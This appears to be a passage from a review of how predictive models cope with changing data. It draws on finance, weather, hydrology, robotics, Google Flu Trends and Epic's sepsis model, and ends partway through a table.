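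A simple case shows how the limit arises. Suppose that training on *n* megabytes of current text leaves an excess error of *k*/*n*, and that old text adds a fixed amount δ for what has changed since. The equivalent size *m* of *n* megabytes of old text is then given by

$$\frac{k}{m}=\frac{k}{n}+\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{\delta}{k}.$$

If 100 MB of old text is worth 50 MB of new text, δ/*k* must be 1/100. Ten megabytes of old text are then worth 9.1 MB, a gigabyte is worth 91 MB, and no amount is worth more than 100 MB. The share of value lost therefore grows with the amount of old data, from about 9% at 10 MB to about 91% at a gigabyte. This is why Valavi and colleagues say that a fixed annual discount, of the kind accountants use for machinery, does not work for data.

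The ceiling of 100 MB depends on the assumed formula. If the excess error fell with the square root of *n* instead, the same measurement would imply a ceiling of about 580 MB, and the error of language models usually falls even more slowly. The Reddit experiment therefore doesn't establish the value of an unlimited archive, only that of the one quantity of text it tested.

Valavi and colleagues conclude from this that a small company with little current data should use its whole archive, but that as new data arrive faster it should start discarding the oldest data, because they can make the model worse. A large archive also protects a company less than one might expect, since a competitor with enough recent data can do as well.

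### Window and model together

Capponi and colleagues' bound shows why the training window and the model's complexity have to be chosen together. They tested the idea by replaying historical data from the American stock market from January 1990 to November 2016. Using new models every month, they predicted the returns of 17 industry portfolios, such as cars, food and utilities, from 129 indicators.

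One comparison was between a linear model trained on the latest 64 months, a random forest trained on the same 64 months, and a random forest trained on all the data so far. During each of the three recessions in the period, the linear model beat the full-history random forest in more than half of the industries. In several calmer years, such as 1994 and 1996, the 64-month random forest beat the full-history one in at least half of the industries.

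The recession of 1990, however, provides no evidence about the effect of window length, because the data begin in September 1987 and the latest 64 months were then the same as the full history. The linear model's advantage that year can only have come from its simplicity or from luck.

Capponi and colleagues also compared their procedure for choosing the model and the window jointly with alternatives that judge the candidate models by their record over a fixed stretch of the past. The *R²* here measures the improvement over always predicting a return of zero:

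| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint selection | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Record over 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Record over 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Record over all months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

Joint selection raised *R²* by 14% over the best alternative, from 0.043 to 0.049, which reduced squared error by about 0.6%. Gains this small are normal for stock returns, which are mostly unpredictable, and can still be worth money. More interestingly, joint selection did well in all three recessions, while a different fixed stretch was best in each.

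The 1990 recession shows that a few months of data can change the result. Only 33 to 37 months of history existed during that recession, so the fixed stretches in the table differed by at most five months. Yet the shortest, at 32 months, produced a positive *R²*, while the other two produced a clearly negative one. From July 1990 the shortest stretch no longer included October 1987, when the stock market crashed, and that month may explain much of the difference.

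### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that a short window calls for a complex model, whereas the results so far suggest a simple one. They predict the monthly return of the whole American stock market from 15 standard indicators, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. They turn these into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a random combination of the indicators, and fit a linear model to as few as the last 12 months. The model then has a thousand times as many weights as months, so infinitely many solutions fit the 12 returns perfectly, and in the most extreme version the method takes the one with the smallest weights.

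The strategy did well in a replay of data from 1926 to 2020, although it seems prone to overfitting. Investors judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average excess return over a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Adjusting holdings to the forecasts improved the annual Sharpe ratio by up to about 0.47 compared with holding the market. The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

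Most of the models had a clearly negative *R²*, meaning that their forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast. Kelly and colleagues explain that a forecast can be useful for trading even if it is a poor estimate of the return. Suppose the return is 0.1*z* plus noise, where *z* is a known signal with variance 1 and the return's total variance is also 1. A model that predicts *z* instead of 0.1*z* has an *R²* of −0.8 because its forecasts are ten times too large. But they get the direction of the return right exactly as often as the correct forecasts do, and an investor who scales down the bets earns the same Sharpe ratio.

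### Did the model learn anything?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money in the replay but denies that it learned how to from the data. When a linear model has more features than training months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns, here the last 12. Each month's weight depends on how similar its indicators were to today's. With thousands of these random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

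$$e^{-2d^2},$$

where *d* is the distance between their indicators.

With many decades of data, this would be a sensible way to forecast, because the model could find earlier times when dividends, interest rates and other indicators looked as they do now and average the returns that followed. But these indicators change slowly, so within a single year the most similar month is nearly always the latest one. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to the latest returns, which makes it a *momentum* strategy, a bet that recent gains or losses will continue. When the indicators are volatile, the distances between months grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy also takes smaller positions.

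None of this depends on whether momentum is profitable. To show how little the 12,000 features add, Nagel wrote down a rule with the same two properties:

$$\text{forecast}=\frac{0.05}{\sigma^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}.$$

Here $r_{t-k}$ is the return *k* months before the latest one, and σ² is the average variance of the indicators over the 12 months. Before the scaling by σ², the latest return gets a weight of 15% and the oldest 1%. Nagel compared the strategies by their *information ratio*, which is like a Sharpe ratio but counts only the return that market movements don't explain. The simple rule had an information ratio of 0.39 and the large model 0.26. After allowing for the simple rule, about a third of the large model's extra return remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

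Nagel then altered the historical returns by adding an artificial component that made a good month more likely to be followed by bad ones. A model that learned from its data should have stopped betting on momentum. The large model kept doing so, and its information ratio fell to −0.19, though with so much added noise this result is only borderline statistically significant.

The model probably couldn't have done better with so little data. In the added component, returns one or two months apart have correlations of −0.15 to −0.19. An estimate of such a correlation from 12 months of data has a standard error of about 0.29, so a year of data can't even reliably show whether returns tend to continue or reverse.

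Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that the recent criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides on the debate, they make three points against Nagel. First, anyone who changes only the returns should expect the model to miss how returns relate to the indicators. Second, Nagel's rule is a *distillation*, a simple copy of the complex model. Third, when they replaced the indicators with equally slow-moving fake ones unrelated to returns, the model stopped working, which suggests it had been using real information.

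In reply to the last point, Nagel argues that their fake indicators were equally volatile at all times, so the model could no longer reduce its bets in turbulent periods. In his own version, he randomly flipped the direction of each indicator's unexpected movements but kept their size. This removes most of the indicators' information about returns but keeps the timing of calm and turbulent periods. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. Nagel admits that the test is imperfect because volatility itself may help predict returns.

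Nagel's argument about the 12-month case is the stronger one. A good copy doesn't prove that the original learned nothing, but the experiment with reversed returns doesn't rely on the copy. If the model had merely failed to find a relation, it should have earned nothing extra, but it bet in the wrong direction. Nagel still expects large models to be useful when there is enough data, and thinks that a related method trained on 360 months of individual stock returns probably did find real patterns.

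A separate dispute concerns how performance depends on size. According to *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025), Daniel Buncic found that the steady improvement with more features came from leaving out the model's constant term and from how the original study combined results from different random draws. Without these choices, a linear model with just the 15 indicators did better. Kelly and Malamud respond that Buncic averages the forecasts of many small random models, which in effect produces one complex model.

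### How much data would be enough

Fallahgoul derives theoretical lower bounds on the data that any method would need. If the indicators can explain 2% or 3% of the variation in monthly returns, learning the relation with 12,000 features takes more than 25 to 30 years of data. He concludes that something simpler must explain the success of the 12-month models.

A rough calculation shows why the number is so large, even before accounting for complexity. An *R²* of 2% corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. Even with a single indicator, it takes about 200 months of data, or nearly 17 years, to distinguish that correlation from zero by two standard errors.

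Such bounds apply to the hardest case, in which the signal could be anywhere among the features. Kelly and Malamud distinguish a model's "nominal" complexity, the number of features per observation, from its "effective" complexity, which can be much lower, as with the kernel classes described earlier. This distinction is a reasonable defence of large models in general, but detecting one weak indicator still requires 17 years of data.

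Another way to check whether a strategy's success was a coincidence is to try the method on different historical data. *Virtue or Mirage* (Kilic, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper revised in June 2026, does this with the exchange rates of eight currencies against the dollar. It uses 12,000 features, windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, and two sets of economic indicators.

With short windows, the large model reduced the squared error by up to 97% compared with ordinary regression, but ordinary regression forecasts very poorly when it has only a dozen observations. The usual standard for exchange rates is the forecast that nothing will change, which economists have struggled to beat since the 1980s. The large model beat it for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen with one set of indicators, and only for the yen with the other. The average *R²* across the eight currencies was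 never above zero, however strongly Kilic penalised large weights.

One trading strategy based on the large model reached a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40 with the longest window. Most of that performance disappeared when Kilic added a constant term to the model. Without the constant, the model had used the indicators to reproduce each currency's average trend, so the strategy profited from the trend rather than from predicting changes.

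Kilic also used Kelly and colleagues' theory to estimate how much signal each feature carried, and could not distinguish the amount from zero. Under the theory, the penalty on large weights should then be about a trillion to ten trillion times stronger than the one used for stocks, which in practice means predicting no change. The exchange-rate results therefore don't contradict the theory, since it doesn't predict that the method will work without a signal, but they do show that success in one market is weak evidence that the method will work in another.

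### There is only one past

All twenty thousand simulated deployments replay the same Basel weather data, which cover only 2010 to 2020 and so contain about ten separate years to train on. Starting a simulation a day later changes almost nothing about the data it uses, so these simulations provide much less evidence than twenty thousand independent deployments would.

Industries that rise and fall together also provide less evidence than the same number of independent industries. If one model's advantage over another has a correlation of 0.5 between any two industries, its average over 17 industries is only about as precise as an average over two independent ones.

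Abrupt breaks are the changes users most need to know about, and the rarest in historical data. The three recessions in Capponi and colleagues' replay covered only 31 of its 323 months. A method with an even chance of beating its rival in any one recession will win all three one time in eight. The recessions also had such different causes (an oil shock, a collapse in technology shares followed by a terrorist attack, and a banking crisis) that even winning all three would leave much doubt about the next one.

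Researchers have also tested strategies on the same years of data many times. Each replay may keep later data away from the model, but not from the person who designs it. Kelly and colleagues make forecasts from the 1930s onwards using 15 indicators that finance researchers selected after seeing decades of market data. People also tend to publish the strategies that worked. Among 100 independent strategies with no skill, the best will on average appear to be 2.5 standard errors above zero. Kelly and colleagues' main result is about 3 standard errors above zero, which would be strong evidence from a single attempt, but nobody knows how many other strategies people have tried on the same data.

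In Nagel's charts, almost all the gains of the 12,000-feature strategy, and of his simple rule, came before the 1970s, so an investor who discovered either of them then would have gained little from it since. Even a real pattern may not last once people find it. Capponi and colleagues cite research showing that indicators predict returns less well after they become widely known. A replay cannot include the trades that investors would have made if they had known about the model at the time.

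## Tests on weather, rivers and control systems

Physical systems allow a sharper test than markets do, because investors have only one history to learn from and nobody has equations for how a market would behave in new conditions. Air, rivers and wheeled robots obey laws that also hold outside the recorded range, so researchers can compare a learned model with a simulator, or check whether its predictions for a warmer climate are physically plausible. Weather records are also detailed enough that researchers can leave the most extreme events out of a model's training data and then test the model on them.

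### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet and tested it on such storms. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. It was trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each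 version five times with different random seeds and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained on strong storms predicted Hurricane Lee of 2023 fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts of its pressure fell below 970 hPa. Without those storms in training, every forecast stayed above 980 hPa, the level of a moderate Category 3 storm. Results for the other cyclones were similar. When a forecast started after the storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the network trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken.

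An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The network did generalise from one ocean to another. Two further versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both predicted Category 5 storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. The version without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the network trained on the full dataset on 3 of the 13 cyclones there. Winter storms outside the tropics have equally low pressures, but training on them did not make up for the missing cyclones because their winds and pressures are related differently.

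In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm, but two learned weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. They may have done this without extrapolating. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. When the researchers trained GraphCast further on data with rain from such storms outside the Dubai area capped at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while its global accuracy hardly changed.

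However, capping the rain keeps the storms in the training data, so GraphCast is trained to predict no more than 30 mm even from a very moist storm. This would also undermine any ability to extrapolate. The experiment therefore shows that the Dubai forecast depended on data from elsewhere, but it does not rule out that GraphCast could have extrapolated if those data had been removed instead. The cyclone experiment is better evidence on whether it can extrapolate.

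A model can also fail on events similar to those in its training data. For the five heaviest rainstorms of this type in 2020–2023, which dropped 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because training favours smoother forecasts. It penalises a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place twice, once for the rain the model missed and once for the rain it wrongly predicted.

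### Record heat

Smoothing is also central to a dispute about record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared learned models with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physical model. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind at a grid point broke its record since 1979 for that calendar month. These included 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can break records at thousands of grid points. Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the more a record exceeded the old one.

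*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison between the learned models and HRES is unfair. The learned models minimise squared error, so each forecast is an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. If there is a 10% chance of a record 42 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C, a model that forecasts the average will predict 36.6 °C and miss the record if it occurs.

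This explains why such models predict too few records, but not why HRES came closer to the temperatures that occurred. A single simulation drawn at random from the same possibilities would give 42 °C one time in ten and 36 °C otherwise, so its forecasts would also average 36.6 °C on the days when the heat comes. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the physical ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, so it must differ in some other way, perhaps through its finer grid.

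Their own comparison avoids the problem by using *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. For record heat in 2022, three days ahead, the probabilities from the learned ensembles WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had 24% and 21% lower error than those from the European centre's physical ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. But a simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so its main fault on this measure was that its forecasts were too cool and too close together. The learned ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected physical ensemble.

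The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records for 2022, and only 317,268 are in both. The learned ensembles performed clearly better on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also performed better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by smaller margins. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they do not rule out that the models have trouble extrapolating. A record for London may be ordinary heat in Madrid, so many local records may test whether a model can apply what it learned in one place to another, which worked for Dubai.

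Results for cyclone forecasts are similarly mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the European physical ensemble, but underestimated their peak winds by more than the ensemble did. Average accuracy can also hide errors in storm paths. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths in 2020–2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns.

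More data on strong storms can correct much of the error in predicted wind strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It predicts intensity better than specialised regional physical models such as HAFS, but this does not establish how it would handle a storm stronger than any in the database.

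### Wet years and dry years

In the 1980s, hydrologists commonly fit models that predict a river's flow from rain and temperature, then tested them on a later part of the same record, which usually had much the same climate. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed matching the difficulty of the test to the task. For a river without measurements, the modeller should test on a neighbouring river left out of the fitting. For a changed climate, Klemeš proposed the *differential split-sample test*, in which the modeller fits the model to wet years and tests it on dry ones if the future is likely to be drier, or does the reverse if it is likely to be wetter. Klemeš considered passing such tests necessary for trusting a model, but not sufficient.

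Behfar, Booij and Nourani gave this test to a deep learning model, an older type of neural model and two *conceptual* models, which represent a river basin as a few connected stores of water. All four could reproduce the response to rain, but the conceptual models did better when the climate differed between fitting and testing.

Dry years are difficult even for models that have trained on other dry years. In *EvoBench* (2026), every model did worse in dry years than in wet ones. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the largest gap, scoring 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones on a measure similar to *R²*. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which divides the squared error by the variance of the flow. If flow varies less in dry years, the same error gives a lower score.

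*Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result for floods. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory that suits slow processes such as melting snow, stayed relatively accurate on extreme floods compared with a conceptual model and the US National Water Model, even when its training period contained no such floods. The LSTM may not have had to extrapolate as far as in the cyclone experiment, because "extreme" here means rare for a particular river. It was trained on many rivers, and a flow that is extreme for a river in a dry region may be ordinary for one in a wet region.

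### Rivers under four degrees of warming

No river has a record from a climate 4 °C warmer than its present one, so Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, looked for a prediction that physics constrains. Warmer air can evaporate more water, which leaves less for the river. Older formulas estimate this *evaporative demand* from temperature alone. Better ones use the energy from sunlight and give a much smaller increase under warming. A sound model should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow when given the energy-based estimate.

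A study of 212 river basins around the Great Lakes used 141 for training and the rest for testing. On historical flows, an LSTM was clearly more accurate than three conceptual models. The study then raised all temperatures by 4 °C, left the rain unchanged, and recalculated evaporative demand in two ways, one based on temperature and the other on energy. The conceptual models predicted that average flow would fall by 17–25% with the temperature-based demand and by 6–9% with the energy-based demand. The LSTM predicted a fall of 20% even with the energy-based demand.

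The LSTM had apparently learned to use temperature as a sign of evaporation. Hot periods are usually sunny, so this works on historical data, including held-out data from the same climate. The correlation no longer holds if the air warms without more sunlight.

Training on more rivers fixes some errors of this kind. In earlier work that Wi and Steinschneider describe, a network trained on 15 Californian rivers often wrongly predicted that warming would increase annual flow. A network trained on 531 rivers across the United States made this mistake less often, probably because it could learn from rivers in warmer places. Another ten years of data from the same rivers would add much less, since the climate would be nearly the same. But the 531-river network still predicted an unrealistic loss of 25% in the Great Lakes test. Hot weather tends to be sunny almost everywhere, so data from more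 rivers mostly repeats the misleading correlation.

Models can also respond too weakly to changed conditions. *HydroTuring* (2026) feeds artificial weather into river models and checks their responses. An LSTM for flood forecasting passed 5 of its 11 checks. The LSTM correctly predicted less flow under warming, but for three of five random seeds the drop was smaller than the benchmark's minimum. Over two years without rain, it predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 mm a day, about 220 mm in total, whereas a real river would dwindle as the ground dried out.

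Short records cause a different problem for reservoirs, whose operators must keep enough water for droughts and enough empty space for floods. A computer can search for the water-release rules that would have worked best on past flows. Twenty years of daily flows contain 7,300 measurements but may include only three large floods. If all three came in late February, the rule that scores best on that record keeps the lake full until mid-February, and a January flood would then overflow it. In *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir control policy*, Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020) tested two remedies at Folsom Reservoir in California. Their preprint cites earlier findings that such rules overfit the particular sequence of floods and droughts there. Choosing rules by their results on a separate part of the record improved the balance between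 water supply and flood risk on new flows, as did some ways of combining several rules.

### How errors compound in a closed loop

Release rules also affect their own later inputs, because water released today is not in the lake tomorrow. In such a *closed loop*, a small error can lead to conditions absent from the training data, where further errors are more likely. For example, if a car trained on a careful driver's recordings drifts towards the verge, it soon has a view of the road that the recordings do not contain.

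Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for a model that imitates an expert. Let *e* be the model's average chance of error per step on the states the expert visits, let the task last *T* steps, and let each step cost at most 1. In the worst case, the first error takes the model into unfamiliar states from which it never recovers, so it can lose every remaining step. The chance that an error has happened by any given step is at most *eT*, and there are *T* steps, which gives

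$$\text{extra cost}\le eT\times T=eT^2.$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the limit on the extra loss is 10. If errors did not alter later inputs, the limit would be *eT*, or 0.1. The extra loss reaches 10 only if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the worst case is about 5.

Held-out error on the expert's recordings measures *e* but not the model's ability to recover from mistakes. If the model can always get back on course within five steps, the extra cost is at most about 5*eT*, or 0.5. Two models with the same held-out error can therefore differ in extra cost by a factor of ten or more.

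FourCastNet has a related problem with instability, because a five-day forecast feeds the network's output back in as input 20 times. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to the training inputs to keep these forecasts stable. A few forecasts from the network trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hectopascals, but only because they had become unstable.

### Choosing a test for a robot

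Many robots use a model to predict their own movements, and developers often test such models by having them predict many steps ahead without new measurements. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) checked whether this test identifies the model that controls a robot best. Their simulated robot followed a figure-eight path using inaccurate wheel sensors and occasional sightings of landmarks. They compared six ways of estimating its position under 24 sensing conditions, such as noisy measurements or periods without landmark sightings.

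One offline test replayed a recorded drive with all its measurements. The other let each estimator run for 20 steps, or two seconds, without landmarks. They compared both with how far the robot strayed from the path when it steered by each estimator:

| Offline test | Rank correlation with control error | Wrong choice of estimator | Average cost of choosing by this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, position error | 0.92 | 5 of 24 conditions | 0.5 cm |
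| 20 steps without landmarks | 0.77 | 18 of 24 conditions | 2.7 cm |

The correlations arise partly because poor sensing makes every estimator less accurate, so the wrong choices are more informative. Most of these added little error, but the worst choice by the 20-step test added 12 cm.

Leaving out landmark updates made the test less reliable than lengthening the prediction did. Over 80 steps with landmark updates at every step, the rank correlation was 0.90. Without any updates it fell to 0.32, and selecting by the test gave the wrong estimator in all 24 conditions, which added an average of 76 cm of error. An estimator that drifts badly on its own can still work well if it corrects itself at the next landmark. Raghavan and Singh therefore recommend testing with the same pattern of measurements that the robot will have in use. For a robot that must go long periods without measurements,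 the test without updates would be the right one. They simulated only one type of robot, so the figures may not carry over to others.

### Do physical constraints help?

Building physical laws into a learned model that breaks them helps only if those laws restrict the part of the prediction that goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a basin in a year, of which 400 mm reaches the river and 600 mm evaporates. For the same rainfall under warming, a model could predict a plausible 7.5% drop in flow, to 370 mm, with 630 mm of evaporation, or an implausible 20% drop, to 320 mm, with 680 mm of evaporation. Both predictions conserve water, so requiring conservation alone would not rule out the implausible one.

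Wi and Steinschneider found that an LSTM constrained to conserve water gave similar losses with either formula for evaporative demand. When they also built in the relation between demand and evaporation, the losses differed between the two formulas much as they did in the conceptual models, and the network remained more accurate than those models on historical flows.

A constraint can also make predictions worse. In Frame and colleagues' flood experiment, forcing the LSTM to conserve water reduced its accuracy on extreme events. Errors in the data are one possible reason. If rain gauges miss some of the rain, the river can carry more water than the records account for, and only an unconstrained network can learn to correct for the difference.

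For cyclones, Sun and colleagues checked a law that relates wind to pressure:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the wind speed around it, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *g* is gravity and *f* reflects the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy this law, whether or not the model was trained on strong storms. The version trained on strong storms predicted intensity far better but did not satisfy the law any more closely, so enforcing the law might not have helped the version trained without them.

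Another approach is to use a physical model for the main prediction and train a network to correct it. Raghavan and Singh's best estimator under normal conditions did this with a Kalman filter, which combines equations of motion with landmark sightings. The robot's typical distance from the path was 21 cm with the filter alone and 16 cm with the network's corrections. When the same kind of network corrected a cruder method, which only adds up wheel movements, the distance was 69 cm. But during the longest periods without landmarks, the filter could do better on its own. Training on longer gaps between landmarks helped one network in the longest gaps, but made another worse at every length tested, with its error in the longest gaps rising from 34 to 82 cm.

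Physical models can also contain a relation that fails in new conditions. Zhang and colleagues attribute HRES's success on records to equations that still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded. But when Wi and Steinschneider gave the conceptual river models the temperature-based formula for demand, those models predicted about as large a loss of flow as the LSTM did, because the formula relies on the same historical link between heat and sunshine.

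## Records of deployed systems

A deployed system is exposed to changes that no researcher chose. Some come from its users or the company that runs it, and replaying old data cannot reproduce these changes.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with a flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same figure from doctors' reports, but typically two weeks late. To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC values and kept the best matches.

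If those values had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. But flu comes every winter, so searches for anything else that comes every winter match it much better. The engineers noticed this with searches about high school basketball and removed them by hand. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version completely missed the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, which came outside the usual season. This fits their explanation, because the pandemic separated flu from winter, much as the coloured digit experiments separated shape from colour.

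Google's engineers updated the flu model in 2009, but it later began to overestimate flu instead of underestimating it. From August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. The errors were visible because the CDC kept publishing its own figures. A simple forecast from the CDC's older reports and the time of year had a 36% lower average error than Google's model. Combining the two gave an average error 52% lower than that of Google's model alone, so the searches still contained useful information about flu.

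The usual explanation for Google Flu Trends' overestimates was that alarming news stories in the 2012–13 season had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but it cannot explain more than two years of overestimates, and the model had worked during earlier scares. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu, which would be a concept shift.

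The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began two months after the first of these reports. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, and it reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so outsiders could not check which change, if any, had affected those terms.

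### A sepsis model and its definition of sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing scores 0.5.

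*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap comes from differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and counted alerts, rather than from the model failing to transfer to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes these differences in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and did not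 credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition is not the one that matters to patients.

A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
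|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because any model has less information early in a stay. But a score of 0.53 means the model could hardly tell the patients apart before their doctors began to investigate. Like the kidney models that relied on the timing of blood tests, it had probably learned to detect signs that a doctor was already worried, and a warning at that point comes too late to be of much use.

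*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

In spring 2020, the mix of patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, with at most one alert per patient, so the model flagged 9% of patients. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so it flagged 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off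 in April.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, but that alone cannot account for the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker.

The alert count is good evidence that the inputs had shifted and that nurses had more alerts to deal with. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model became less accurate. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. Those alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial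 infections.

### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

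Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, starting when each began to use it. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
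|---|---|---|---|---|
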